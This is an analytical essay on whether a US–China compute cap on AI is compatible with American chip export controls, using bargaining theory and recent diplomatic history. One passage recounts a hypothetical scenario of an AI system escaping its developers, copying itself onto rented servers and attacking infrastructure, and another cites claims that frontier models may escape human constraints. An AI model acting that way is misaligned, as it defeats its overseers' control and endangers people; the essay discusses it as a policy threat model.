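Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem. Two governments may understand each other's motives perfectly and both prefer a certain deal to fighting, yet fail to agree to it because one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply. Knowing each other better does not help, because the distrust comes from what each side will be able to do.

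The usual case involves a shift in power, as in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might in principle have promised not to exploit its future strength in the Balkans, but Fearon considers such a promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that a declining state may act early even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peacetime terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

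*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Two sides are dividing something worth B in total over time. Through war or some other costly unilateral step, side 1 can secure M₁ now and side 2 can secure M₂. Side 1 expects to become stronger and be able to secure a larger amount, M₁′, in the next period. Both sides weight the next period by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, relative to this one.

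To keep the peace, side 1 must offer side 2 at least M₂. The most it can credibly offer is everything now, plus whatever will be left later after it has taken M₁′ for itself. Any larger promise is worthless because side 1 could simply break it when the time came. The offer falls short, and bargaining fails, when

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂)

Agreement fails when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount the two countries gain by agreeing instead of each acting alone.

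In Powell's model of preventive war, when governments give enough weight to the future, a government prefers to fight now if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d ÷ (1 − d), where d is the share of what is at stake that fighting would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, the rise must exceed 25 percentage points, and no rise is large enough if war would destroy half or more.

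That last result suggests that nuclear powers should rarely choose war for this reason. But Powell's condition applies to any way of securing a share that sacrifices some of what is at stake, and refusing a compute cap or quietly breaking one sacrifices far less than a war. If the step sacrificed only 5% of the stakes, an expected shift of a little over five percentage points would meet the condition. No one can measure the stakes of an AI race that precisely, but the comparison shows why two governments with no wish to fight might still be unable to agree on a cap.

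Both sides of a bargain over the controls face this problem. China has to worry that the United States will use its reserve, and an American promise not to use it becomes harder to believe as the reserve grows. The United States has to worry about what China would do with imported chips, because they are a source of future power that Washington could not easily take back after lifting the controls.

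Fearon describes a similar case from 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, though both sides clearly wanted to avoid it. American officials could similarly reason that a chip sale might be tolerable in itself but weaken the US position in every later dispute.

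Later work by Fearon, which Powell recounts, qualifies this pessimism. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides can keep making them without a war. An abrupt change can lead to war, but Powell finds that it must be fairly large if fighting always destroys a fixed share of what is at stake. More chips shorten breakout time gradually, so small sales would be safer for Washington than one large one. The exception would be a sale that brought China's breakout time below the time the United States needed to detect a violation and respond.

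Keeping the controls reduces the American half of the commitment problem but not the Chinese half. Fearon notes that a state whose growing strength alarms its rival may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of that strength, a remedy that could work for either half. European states that acquired territory sometimes allowed others compensating gains for this reason. By the same logic, the United States could have an interest in shrinking its reserve if China would otherwise refuse the cap or prepare to break it.

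### If China expects to catch up

China might see little point in accepting a cap now if it expected to catch up with the United States. Rhodium Group's scenarios only weakly support that expectation, at least for computing power before 2030. If Washington took a transactional approach and channelled Chinese demand through American cloud companies, the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms would peak at seven in 2027. It would fall to five or three by 2030, depending on Chinese chip production. If Washington strictly enforced tighter controls, the ratio would reach 12 in 2027, then either rise to 17 or fall to five by 2030.

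China doesn't reach parity by 2030 in any of these cases. But China's leaders may be more optimistic than Rhodium's analysts, or may expect better algorithms to make up for a shortage of chips.

The cap can still be a good deal for China even if it expects to catch up with the United States. In the example with a cap of 20, China reaches the American level of use as soon as its stock doubles, whereas without a cap it must catch up while American compute is also growing. China loses from the cap only if it expects to overtake the United States. Suppose American compute stayed at 100 and China's doubled each year from 10. China would pass the United States in the fourth year, reaching 160, and a cap of 20 would deny it that lead. It would have to weigh that lead against the three years or more in which the United States, without a cap, would still be ahead and might build something decisive.

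If Washington also expected China to overtake the United States, it would have a strong reason to sign, since a cap would restrain China when restraint mattered most. It would also have the most reason to keep the controls. A China with a fast-growing stock of compute could comply for a few years and then break out from a much better position, and the controls would slow that growth. Keeping them might well determine whether Washington signed.

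The United States would need the agreement less if it were confident of its lead. *America First*, an essay on the Substack site mtslive, points out that the case for coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could slow down by itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least for a time, if strong export controls and very strong protection of American models preserve the US lead.

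In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Slowing down alone might therefore hurt the US less than people fear. Lifland and colleagues hope to extend domestic limits into an international agreement later.

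The controls can therefore make Washington more willing to slow down but less interested in a treaty. If the US lead is safe without a treaty, American negotiators have little reason to make concessions for one. China might then get some American restraint without conceding anything, but Washington could end it at any time, and Chinese inspectors would have no right to check it. Signing would benefit China by making that restraint harder to end and open to inspection.

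### If China fears an American superintelligence

The comparison changes if Beijing believes the United States is close to building a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, that could give America lasting dominance. American restraint would then matter far more to China than the missing ten units of allowance.

Scher and Thiergart describe such a case, in which an American company working with the government has a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country has stolen the system. China fears that Americans will use it to improve AI rapidly to well above human level, and it threatens war if development continues. To avoid a war that might become nuclear, the two governments sign a mostly one-directional agreement, under which China checks that American AI development is moving slowly. Because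 China has little compute, most of the monitoring takes place in the United States.

The story is set in early 2026 and is presented as a plausible future, not the main prediction. Its 80% share is close to the estimate for American cloud companies at the end of 2025. The rest is invented, so the story can show only that such a bargain makes sense on its own assumptions. In the story, China accepts the bargain while still short of chips because the alternative is an intelligence explosion it cannot join.

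China might also receive the previous generation of AI models, or a share of the economic gains. These could compensate it for the imbalance while leaving the controls in place. Sharing models would carry a risk for Washington, because if Lifland and colleagues are right that Chinese companies learn from American models, access to recent ones could reduce the compute China needs for a breakout.

In this scenario, Washington signs to avoid a war. Keeping the controls might reassure it that China could not overtake it during the slowdown, but that is not its main reason for agreeing, and a sufficiently frightened American government might give them up too. The agreement depends on whether Washington believes the threat of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's ideas, finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.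 Powell's arithmetic suggests otherwise, since a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the two countries were bargaining over.

But Powell's model assumes that the losses from fighting stay constant, and a superintelligence might change them. If it would let the United States win a later conflict with few losses, China could expect almost nothing from future bargaining and might prefer to take a terrible risk now. Beijing would also have strong reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so American officials could not assume the threat was sincere.

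The unequal reserves would trouble China most if it signed out of fear of an American breakout, because the United States would still have 95 units in reserve after signing. Five or ten more Chinese units would do little to stop the United States from using them. Beijing would have better reason to demand inspectors in American data centres and a smaller American stock than to make ending export controls its first condition.

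### If both fear losing control of AI

In another of their stories, Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI system that escapes its developers and copies itself onto rented servers. It attacks critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. Both governments conclude that they are heading for something worse, but each worries that the other will keep racing. They agree to restrict new training runs and to verify the restriction.

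Each country now gains from its own restraint as well as its rival's. Losing AI development under a cap of 5 was a disadvantage for China in the earlier comparison, but here it is partly a benefit. China also loses less by leaving its allowance unfilled if filling it would be dangerous.

How much the reserves matter depends on how strong the fear is. Fearon contrasts two situations. In the first, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can trust a truce, and repeated dealings don't help, because one who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to retaliate. In the second, a "stag hunt", neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to, and Fearon thinks talking should usually solve the problem.

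If both governments believed that a forbidden system would escape control no matter who built it, they would be in a stag hunt. Neither would want to use its reserve first, and lifting the controls would be less dangerous for the United States. If either government believed that it alone could control such a system, both would again have a reason to act first, as the gunslingers do.

American statements so far express fear of both AI and China. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress because of dangers that include losing control of AI. He also writes that declining to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, and he said he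 did not know, because China might not pause. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues more generally that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

Rhodium Group describes the position of Anthropic and many supporters of the controls in similar terms. On this view, if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, so Washington should tighten the controls as far as it can. But a verified cap would also slow China. The argument therefore supports either measure alone, and it supports both only if Washington doubts that the cap will hold.

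Washington might well have such doubts. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on cross-border risks by making each country more confident that the other was complying. If inspectors could reliably detect a breakout at once, Washington would need the controls less. If they could detect almost nothing, the controls might not slow China enough to make American restraint seem safe. The controls would most help secure an American signature if Washington expected to detect a violation but needed some weeks to confirm it and restart its own work.

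## What China has asked for

Beijing regularly demands an end to the American chip restrictions, but there is no public sign that it has made their removal a condition for dealing with Washington on AI. In negotiations, it has asked for less than it demands publicly. Chinese negotiators have pushed hardest against new restrictions and for access to the software and memory that Chinese companies need to make their own chips. Beijing has turned down finished American chips that Washington was willing to sell.

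Chinese officials may use the same indignant words for a condition they would walk away from a deal over, a preference they would give something up to get, and a talking point they can repeat without giving anything up. To tell these apart, what China has accepted, refused or made concessions for is better evidence than what its spokespeople have said.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the US sent technical experts to explain where it saw the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, so he should know what happened. But he tells the story to support his argument that China sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology.

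Chinese accounts are more polite but do not contradict him. The foreign ministry's statement after the meeting recorded a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at the university's centre for AI governance, describes a professional exchange about risks, governance and "other respective concerns". It doesn't mention chips, though that last phrase could include them.

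China therefore almost certainly raised the controls in Geneva, but it did not make their removal a condition of agreement. In Lima that November, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls were still in force, and a few weeks later Washington added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The Lima statement required little of China, however. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. The dialogue then lapsed, which the Fudan researchers attribute to the change of administration in Washington, not to a Chinese walkout over chips.

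### The trade talks of 2025

China gained more bargaining power in April 2025, when it began to require licences for exports of several rare earths that carmakers and chipmakers depend on. The resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe.

RANE, a risk-analysis firm, reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators had used rare earths as leverage against the latest American restrictions in the talks of May and June. Those restrictions included an April ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The negotiators also insisted that Washington drop its new controls on chip-design software. The White House lifted the software controls and then, in July, agreed to license the H20.

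The US and China agreed to remove restrictions imposed since 2 April. This left the US chip export controls of 2022 to 2024 in place, but China still resumed supplying rare earths.

RANE also relayed reports that China was pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory. Loosening them would have undone an older restriction that was one of the main limits on Huawei's output. The evidence for this request comes from press reports rather than any document Beijing has published. RANE forecast that China would ask for chipmaking machines next.

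The dispute escalated again in late September, when the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Beijing responded in October with much broader restrictions on rare earths. At the end of that month, Trump and Xi reached a truce that suspended both the blacklist extension and the new rare earth restrictions. As Ganglani recounts, the deal also included lower American tariffs, Chinese purchases of soybeans and a crackdown on the ingredients of fentanyl.

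China had probably never had more leverage over American export policy, but it settled for the suspension of a rule about a month old. The older chip controls may have mattered less to Beijing than its statements suggest, or Chinese negotiators may have known that Washington would not give them up and asked for what they could get. The truce doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case the chip controls did not prevent an agreement that China valued.

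China's official demand is an end to the controls, but in both rounds it mainly sought to reverse recent additions to them. A US promise to add no more would come closer to meeting that narrower demand. But a compute cap would require far more of China than the truce did, so Beijing could reasonably ask for more in return.

### The refusal of the H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. By his visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Fudan researchers put the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, or about 750,000 in total. That is about three-quarters of what Chinese factories might produce this year, measured in H100-equivalents. Added to the 1.8 million already in China, these chips would have shortened a training run of 10^28 FLOP from 161 days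 to about 113.

None had been sold by mid-May. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) says this was because the Chinese authorities would not let companies buy them. Something similar had happened with the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025. Chinese regulators asked companies why they were using it instead of domestic chips and told them to keep it out of government work. Brookings writes that Nvidia then sold none. China had used its rare earths to fight the ban on the H20, then discouraged its own companies from buying the chip once the ban was lifted.

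Trump's explanation in May was that the Chinese "want to try and develop their own". The Fudan researchers object that this leaves out the American terms of sale. The US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which has raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. The researchers argue that accepting these terms would mean recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. They doubt that China will accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

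The refusal has two broad readings, with different implications for a cap. One is that Beijing no longer values access to American chips, in which case Washington would gain very little by offering to sell more of them.

Brookings leans toward this view. It compares chips to payment cards. Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market for about two decades while a national network, UnionPay, caught up, and merchants put up with worse service. Brookings also thinks that China can work around the controls with better model and chip design, and that Chinese leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the strongest model. It quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who says large H200 orders could slow the adoption of domestic chips and recreate a dependence on technology that Washington has often restricted.

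This explains the choices of China's industrial planners better than those of its AI companies. Chinese firms have gone to great trouble to get American computing power, through smugglers and rented data centres abroad, and Brookings concedes that they would be delighted to have more. The government also seems to care about access. When Washington restricted the rentals in November, the Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. It objected partly to American rules reaching into other countries, but it also defended the rentals as normal trade.

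The other reading is that Beijing still wants American technology but would rather have the means of making chips, or a supply that Washington can't cut off. The reported request for memory and the successful push for design software support this. So does the history of the H20, which Chinese companies could buy until April 2025 and then again from July. Brookings suggests Chinese officials concluded that if their companies learned to build competitive models with the H200, Washington would probably block that chip too. The Fudan researchers doubt that China will build critical computing infrastructure on supplies it considers unstable or insecure.

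It is harder to show that China refused the H200 to get something better. No Chinese official seems to have publicly offered to accept the chips in return for chipmaking machines or memory, and a government seeking self-reliance would want the machines anyway. The refusal may also be only partial, since Tang and Tran cite reports that China approved some imports early in 2026.

The second reading is still more convincing, because it explains both the protest over rented compute and the refusal to import chips. Beijing appears to want American computing power as long as it does not displace Huawei or make China's own data centres dependent on Washington. Renting abroad meets those conditions better than importing does, because data centres in China can keep buying Chinese chips.

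This reading is less convenient for Washington, because a lack of chipmaking machines and memory keeps Chinese chip output down for years. A concession there would do the most to shorten the time China would need to break out of the cap later. A reliable supply of chips would be a smaller concession, but the United States would find it hard to promise credibly, because an administration can withdraw a licence within months of granting it, as Chinese officials have already seen.

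### The summits of 2026

At the Beijing summit, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Bloomberg TV that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". But on 15 May Trump first said the subject had not come up, then that it had and that "something could happen on that". Both men also had a reason to play it down, because Congress was considering tighter controls. Greer's remark is therefore weak evidence of what Xi's officials said in private. The remark does fit the summit's result, since the two governments agreed to restart the AI dialogue without announcing any change to the controls.

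In September, the delegations discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled both subjects for the American side, so it would have been easy to link them. But the official list of eight outcomes published by China's foreign ministry puts the AI dialogue and the extension of the trade truce under separate items and doesn't mention chips.

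Chips may be missing from the lists of outcomes simply because the two governments had no agreement on them to announce. Such lists leave out anything one side asked for and didn't get. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng in November that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

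China has given up little in any of the AI agreements it has made while the controls were in force. The Lima statement, the dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents did not require any Chinese company to stop training a model. They are good evidence that Beijing will talk about AI without relief from the controls, but little evidence on whether it would also restrict its own developers without relief.

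### Replies to new restrictions

China's Commerce Ministry has a standard reply to new chip restrictions. When a reporter asked on 4 June 2026 about Washington's efforts to close "loopholes" in the rules, spokesperson He Yongqian said the United States had repeatedly abused export controls, which China had always opposed. She said Washington should correct its practices and stop discriminating against China as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports no deadline or threat.

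At the time, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it before the May summit. The bill would affect the part of the supply chain that Beijing seems to care about most, but the Commerce Ministry does not appear to have responded to it, and the ministry's June statement doesn't name it.

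China responded more sharply to the 16 November rule on remote access. The next day, the ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, asked Washington to return to consultation, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and also said it contradicted what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

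China sometimes acts on such threats. In August it retaliated against measures by two other American agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. It tightened controls on exports of drone parts, put six American entities on a countermeasure list and opened an investigation into imported office equipment. The Commerce Ministry then demanded that Washington revoke its measures immediately, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Over the chip rule in November, however, the ministry only warned of retaliation.

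The rule did not spoil the summit in Shenzhen either. Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. In Xinhua's account of their meeting, Xi told the American side to keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks. On trade, he asked only that each country address the other's concerns. Washington had tightened the rules three days earlier, and chips may well have been among those concerns, but Xi did not name them in public.

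None of this suggests that Beijing would break off relations, or even the AI dialogue, over the controls. But a new restriction during negotiations on a cap could do more damage than the existing ones. Both ministries accused Washington of going back on an understanding, and that accusation would carry more weight if the two countries had signed something. The next sign of what China wants may come with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the dispute has shifted from tariffs towards both sides' export controls, and that the main issue is what conditions an extension would require.

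### What Chinese experts ask for

Chinese scholars who write about AI talks with the United States mostly ask for equal treatment and a calmer political climate. The May 2026 newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several of their views, which it says are not government policy but help shape the debate in China.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, wants reciprocal exchanges on matters such as incident reporting and methods for testing models. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict cloud services, scientific exchange or civilian AI. Cai was not discussing a compute cap, but her principle would be hard to reconcile with export controls that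 Washington could change at will, and easier to reconcile with restrictions that both countries had helped write.

Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes expanding the Lima statement to include other nuclear powers and more detailed rules. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, argues that only China and the United States can create an effective system of governance. In the newsletter's summaries, none of them asks Washington to lift the chip controls first.

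Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, comes closer to naming terms. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This modest request about timing would leave every existing control in place. Washington did not meet it before the Shenzhen summit.

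In an earlier essay, *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) gave a reason why the controls might matter more than this request implies. She wrote that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. On that view, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology with a deeply distrusted country may seem more dangerous than useful. If Chinese leaders reasoned strictly in this way, they might refuse a cap as long as they saw the controls as a sign that Washington meant to hold China back. Xiao thinks AI's unpredictability is weakening this logic, and she recommends limited, technical cooperation that does not depend on broad trust.

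The Fudan researchers give chips the most prominence, calling them the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. But even they expect phased talks on specific technical issues rather than a single comprehensive relaxation of the controls.

These writers are probably more favourable to cooperation than the Chinese government as a whole. Most of them write partly for foreign readers, and people who think the talks are pointless have less reason to publish advice on how to run them. Officials responsible for the chip industry or the armed forces might demand more in return.

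### The compute cap and the calls for a slowdown

No Chinese official appears to have said anything in public about a compute cap. Xiao observed in September that Beijing had not yet set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Those topics do not include a cap. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, spoke of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before their release, keeping human judgment in command, and alerting each other to serious incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

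The closest thing to a Chinese position is the foreign ministry's response to calls in September 2026 for an AI slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they agreed. Two days later, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the ministry's Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

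Guo was milder when the subject came up again the next day. He said that the speed of AI development made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and prevent the technology from getting out of control. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Neither reply accepted or rejected a slowdown, but the second suggests that Beijing might object to a cap negotiated by two countries alone, whatever happened to the export controls.

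Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing was probably more suspicious because the proposal came from Anthropic. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic had published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the export controls to close the gap with American models. The Fudan researchers describe that report as a call for measures to slow China's AI development. A Chinese official who had read both the report and the proposal could easily conclude that Anthropic wanted China to slow down in any event.

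The strongest Chinese warning about the danger appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have a motive for mutual restraint, and that motive would make the export controls matter less to them.

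The essay does not propose a cap or a slowdown, though, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Several of its recommendations would be awkward to combine with a strict cap, including that governments leave industry reasonable room to experiment within firm safety limits and that they provide developing countries with computing power.

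Qing also blames export controls for the lack of cooperation. Without naming the United States, Qing accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing unilateral controls, and says these have reduced trust between the major powers and delayed work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Since a broad consensus is out of reach for now, Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust, rather than with removing the controls. In that order, a limit on frontier training would come very late.

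McGuire doubts that China would agree to a cap at all while it thinks it can catch up. He expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. Some of them believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire wants tighter export controls, so he has a reason to present China as unlikely to agree without them. But a cap that left Washington free to tighten its controls at will would closely resemble what those strategists warn against. Beijing would have much more reason to demand at least a freeze on the controls in return for such a cap than it had in return for a hotline.

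## Whether controls work better as pressure, as a concession or as a threat

American writers who want China to accept limits on AI disagree about what Washington should do with the export controls in the meantime. Chris McGuire and Anthropic want to tighten them. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider trading some of them for a safety pact. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want Washington to be ready to make a threat. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander would leave the controls out of the AI talks.

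Most of these proposals treat the controls as leverage, which is awkward for anyone who also wants to keep them. A restriction that Washington will never lift applies whether or not China signs a cap, so it is hard to see how it could persuade China to sign.

### What turns a restriction into leverage

Washington can pressure China by making it worse off if it refuses a cap, or offer an inducement by making it better off if it signs. Suppose China loses 10 points of AI development a year under the present controls, would lose 16 under tighter controls, and would lose 4 under partial relief. These numbers are invented to illustrate which policies would affect China's decision.

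| What Washington does | Cost to China if it refuses the cap | Cost to China if it signs | Extra reason to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the controls either way | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tightens the controls either way | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Offers relief for signing | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Threatens to tighten unless China signs | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Tightening the controls whatever China does hurts China more but gives it no extra reason to sign. An offer of relief and a threat to tighten each make signing six points more attractive than refusing.

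An offer commits Washington to lifting some controls if China accepts. A threat requires no concession if it works, but if it fails, Washington must either tighten the controls and face retaliation or back down and lose credibility. A threat also leaves China with a burden of 10 after signing, instead of 4 under an offer, which may affect whether China later keeps to the agreement.

A restriction may harm China less with a cap than without one, contrary to the table's assumption that the harm is the same. In the earlier example, the United States could use 100 units of compute and China 10. If tighter controls left China with only 5, the American advantage without a cap would be 20 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Under a cap of 5, each country would use 5 units with or without the tighter controls. Tightening would therefore make this cap more attractive to China even if Washington did not relax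 the controls in return. China would also give up no compute by signing, whereas before the tightening it would have had to withdraw half its compute from AI development.

Tightening the controls would add little to a looser cap's appeal to China. A cap of 20 would reduce the American advantage from 10:1 to 2:1 under the present controls and from 20:1 to 4:1 under the tighter ones, a factor of five in both cases. A restriction that Washington will never lift can be leverage for a tight cap, under which a shortage of chips matters less, but it is poor leverage for a loose cap, because the shortage would still hold China back after it signed.

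### Tightening first and negotiating later

McGuire assumes that Beijing cares more about catching up than about the dangers of AI. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and says it believes it can close the gap, so he expects it to reject any limit that would get in the way. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports a similar attitude in Beijing, where a columnist mentioned the long US–Soviet effort at nuclear coordination and a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence, and the warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some people in the Party take the dangers seriously. But the remark does fit what McGuire reports about Chinese military strategists.

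McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope it then behaved well. It could keep the present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis; Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on nuclear dangers within nine months of that crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls until China saw itself falling far behind. He recommends maximum pressure because the other two options would risk American security by relying on Chinese goodwill or on a disaster to change Beijing's mind.

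McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He notes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, but he does not show how he arrived at the longer lead. A rough calculation from other estimates gives 16 months, not far from his lower figure. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from six times to twelve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate the CNAS researchers cite, a company with half as much compute reaches that capability eight months later. Doubling the gap would then add eight months to the current lead.

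That calculation probably gives compute too much weight. By the same reasoning, a sixfold gap should already have put China more than 20 months behind, but McGuire himself says eight. If the gap keeps producing only about 40% of the predicted delay, strict enforcement would add about three months. To reach 18 months, Washington would probably also have to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models, which chip controls can do only indirectly.

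McGuire's next premise is that a China far behind would welcome talks that placed even modest constraints on American AI. The arithmetic of caps counts against this, because modest constraints amount to a loose cap, and tighter controls do little to make a loose cap more attractive. His argument is stronger if Chinese leaders act out of fear. He imagines them seeing existing American models as a profound risk to their security, in which case they might make concessions for any slowdown they could get. But they might also decide that they needed their own powerful systems more urgently.

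A secure US lead makes a treaty less attractive to Washington, so maximum pressure could make the US unwilling to sign at about the time China became willing.

McGuire also doubts that China would keep its word. He says it has a poor record on arms control commitments, and that its leaders never went through a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. He thinks any agreement on AI is impossible to verify at present. He expects better compliance once China is far behind, because it would fear that superior American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

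Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that "impossible" is too strong. They say the two governments don't need futuristic technology and could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. These auditors would be better at catching a company that cheated in its own data centres than at finding a secret state project, so the proposal answers only part of McGuire's worry.

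McGuire's strategy is hard to combine with a strict cap. If China complies because American models are far better, the United States has to keep that lead for as long as the agreement lasts. A cap tight enough to halt American progress would let China use its allowance to catch up, gradually removing the deterrent. The strategy suits a deal that limits Chinese AI more than American AI, but China has the least reason to sign that kind of deal.

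He wants the dialogue to cover only safety, not the controls. China could not then earn relief from the controls by cooperating, but it could still reduce the pressure by smuggling chips, finding new places to rent them or making more of its own, none of which Washington wants.

### What a longer American lead would be for

Anthropic also wants tighter controls, but its main argument is about what the United States could do with a longer lead. Its report *2028* (2026), published during Trump's visit to Beijing, argues that a close race makes AI less safe in both countries. If Chinese companies are level with American ones or just behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground.

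Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening the controls and acting against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for AI.

The first weakness in this argument is that China may not be the main cause of the haste. Thorbecke observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that American companies often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, but that they seem to face the most pressure from one another. A longer lead over China would not reduce that pressure.

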